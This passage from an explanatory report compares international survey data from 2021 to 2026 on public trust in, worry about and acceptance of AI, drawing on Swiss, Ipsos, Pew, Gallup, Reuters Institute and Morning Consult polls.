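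That is a sensible goal, but the survey can't show whether the fall in trust brought people closer to it. Everett and colleagues explain that people may not trust a system that deserves it, or may trust one that doesn't. Calling the fall a healthy correction would require knowing how reliable the systems were and whether the people who became more cautious had been trusting them too much. The country figures give little sign of such a correction. Willingness to rely on AI did not consistently fall further in countries where it had been highest (the correlation is about −0.1), and in Japan it fell from neutral to clearly unwilling.

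The authors' recommendations don't depend on settling this. They ask governments to introduce enforceable regulation, coordinate internationally and tell people what legal protections they already have. They ask employers to set up oversight of AI, train staff and make it safe for employees to be open about using it. They ask employees to disclose when they use AI and to check its output when it matters.

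The evidence for training is more mixed than the report's conclusions suggest. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but they were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the authors accounted for how often they used AI. Breaches such as uploading company data to public AI tools were also more common at organisations with a policy on generative AI (56%) or a ban on it (67%) than at those with neither (33%). This doesn't show that rules increase misuse, because organisations may adopt them when misuse is already common. Still, the authors conclude that bans may be ineffective and that a policy alone doesn't guarantee compliance.

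## Whether other surveys show the same decline

Other surveys found much the same rise in worry about AI as Lockey's team did, but their results on trust are mixed. Few of them ask about willingness to rely on AI. Most ask whether people worry about AI, accept it for a particular task or trust the companies behind it, and the answers to these questions can change in different ways. Everett and colleagues conclude that trust in AI "is not one thing" but varies between systems, people and contexts. As of early December 2026, Lockey and Gillespie do not appear to have published a newer survey or a journal article on the comparison, so any check on their finding has to come from other people's surveys.

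### Acceptance in Switzerland

The closest parallel comes from Switzerland, which was not one of the 17 countries. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They apparently surveyed different people each time, since they collected answers anonymously, describe no re-interviews and used a statistical test for separate samples. That makes their two-wave study a repeated cross-section, like the comparison by Lockey's team.

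The researchers asked respondents how acceptable each of seven decisions would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". The decisions were spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

| Switzerland, average of seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
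|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.87% | 30.09% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.38% | 22.03% |
| Neutral | 15.10% | 15.69% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.70% | 21.05% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.07% | 10.47% |
| Don't know | 1.89% | 0.67% |

Baumann and colleagues write that acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, though they give four in the caption to their main chart. Most of the change was at the negative end of the scale. The share of people who found AI unacceptable, counting both negative answers, rose from 47% to 52%. The average score fell from about 2.8 to 2.6 out of 5, a small drop like the one in the 17 countries.

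The researchers also asked who should make each decision. The share who wanted humans to decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%. Two-thirds still preferred some combination of human and AI in 2023, down from 72%.

Both questionnaires gave the same definition of AI, with examples such as voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but none of generative AI. This makes it less likely that people gave lower scores in 2023 only because "AI" had come to mean ChatGPT, though the researchers admit they can't be sure everyone kept to the definition.

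Acceptance stayed fairly stable among graduates and fell among people with less education. It fell significantly for five decisions among women, but only for loans among men. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues think news coverage, including stories about hallucinations and bias, probably played a major role, but they didn't test this.

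The dates of the Swiss surveys help narrow down when attitudes changed. Lockey's team ran its surveys two years apart, so trust could have fallen at any point in between. The Swiss had become less accepting of AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release, though some of that change could have come before the release, since the first Swiss survey took place more than nine months before it. Acceptance also differs from trust, since a person may think an AI system is accurate and still object to it deciding on a prisoner's release.

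### Worry rose early and then levelled off

The market research company Ipsos has a longer series on worry. For *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), it interviewed 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries, including 13 of the 17, in May and June 2023. It found that 52% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", 12 points more than in December 2021 (Ipsos gives the rise as 13 points in its summary). Lockey's team found a similar rise in worry, from 49% to 62%, using a different question and later dates.

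Nervousness has hardly changed since. In the 2025 round, which covered 30 countries, 53% were nervous and 52% were excited, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. In 2023, 54% were excited.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026) give the results up to June 2026 in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

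| US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2026 figure is the same as in 2023. Together with the Ipsos and Swiss results, this suggests that much of the rise in worry found by Lockey's team had happened by the middle or end of 2023. These results don't show when trust fell, which may have been later.

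Use of AI kept growing while worry stayed level. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries who had ever used a standalone generative AI system rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use in the USA rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed the wording slightly. These figures support the finding by Lockey's team that use rose, and the Reuters Institute's are firmer than the team's figures for organisations. The level worry fits less well with the idea that people grow warier as they discover AI's faults, because worry should then have kept rising as millions more people tried chatbots.

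The flat average hides a change among the young, whose concern has continued to climb in Pew's surveys.

One Ipsos result conflicts with the findings of Lockey's team. In 2023, 54% of people agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up three points from December 2021. Lockey's team found that the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024. Opinion may have worsened after mid-2023, or people may view AI products more favorably than AI as a whole.

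### Medical uses of AI

Americans' views of medical AI changed much less than their general concern about AI. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better or worse health for patients. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 37% expected better health, 36% worse and 26% little difference. The results were largely the same in 2022.

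The share of adults under 30 expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those aged 65 and over expecting better health rose by eight points, to 42%.

This is a little evidence that people changed their minds about AI as a whole more than about its particular uses. But Swiss women became less accepting of AI in medicine over a shorter period. The results may differ because Pew asked about patients' health, while the Swiss researchers asked about letting AI make the decision. Many Americans who are open to AI in healthcare still want a human to do the final review.

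### Trust in companies that use AI

A collapse in confidence in the organisations behind AI could, in principle, explain the fall in trust, but other surveys show no such collapse.

In the 2023 Ipsos survey, 52% of people said they trusted companies that use AI "as much as I trust other companies", up three points from December 2021. But this measures relative trust, so the result could stay the same even if people had lost trust in all companies.

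The polling company Gallup asks Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's series began after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the release changed attitudes, but it does show that they haven't worsened every year since 2023.

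In Pew surveys in both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Confidence fell among Democrats but rose among Republicans, which left the total unchanged.

### Rising trust in AI brands

Morning Consult, another US polling company, found that trust in the best-known AI brands was rising in most countries. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares trust in April 2025 with trust in April 2026 in 15 countries. Trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of them and fell in the USA, Canada and Australia. Trust in Google's chatbot Gemini rose in all 15. Laughlin describes the distrust as concentrated in the English-speaking world, though trust in both brands rose by 4.6 points in the UK.

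Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing" and subtracts the percentage who distrust it from the percentage who trust it. This score measures trust in a product or company, whereas Lockey's team asked whether people would rely on an AI system's output. Someone could trust Google to behave well and still check every answer from Gemini.

These "net trust" scores can also rise just because a brand becomes better known. Suppose 20% of people trust a chatbot, 10% distrust it and 70% have no opinion, which gives a score of 10. A year later, 35% trust it, 20% distrust it and 45% have no opinion. The score has risen to 15, but among people with an opinion, the share who trust the chatbot has fallen from 67% to 64%.

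Morning Consult's samples ranged from 700 to 5,000 interviews per month for each brand in each country, while Lockey's team questioned about 1,000 people per country in each survey. With only 700 interviews, a change of four or five points in one country could easily be chance. But 12 of the 15 changes were rises, which is harder to attribute to chance, and some of the rises were large. Trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia, and trust in Gemini by 29 points in Brazil.

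The results are consistent with a fall in trust between 2022 and 2024, because Morning Consult's comparison starts three months after Lockey's team finished its second survey. Trust may have fallen and then begun to recover. Brazil would fit that pattern, as would Japan, where willingness to rely on AI had fallen most by 2024. ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares of users in Japan each rose by 15.5 percentage points in the year to April 2026, and Laughlin reports that trust rose along with use.

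Trust levels differ between countries by much more than these changes. The average net trust score for ChatGPT was about 10 in the USA, UK, Canada and Australia, roughly 30 points below the average elsewhere. The Economics Observatory also finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI.

Morning Consult also asked US adults a more direct question: "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" The share answering "not at all" rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, when 1,048 adults were surveyed. The share who trusted AI "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% to 37%. This question is closer to what Lockey's team measured than the brand scores are, but the results cover nine months in one country, long after ChatGPT's release.

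### Attitudes in 2026

Some poll results from 2026 show public opinion that year, but not whether it had changed. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Looking 20 years ahead, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% expected a positive one.

Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement about AI in Pew's survey of 37 countries, along with pessimism about its effects on employment and economic inequality.
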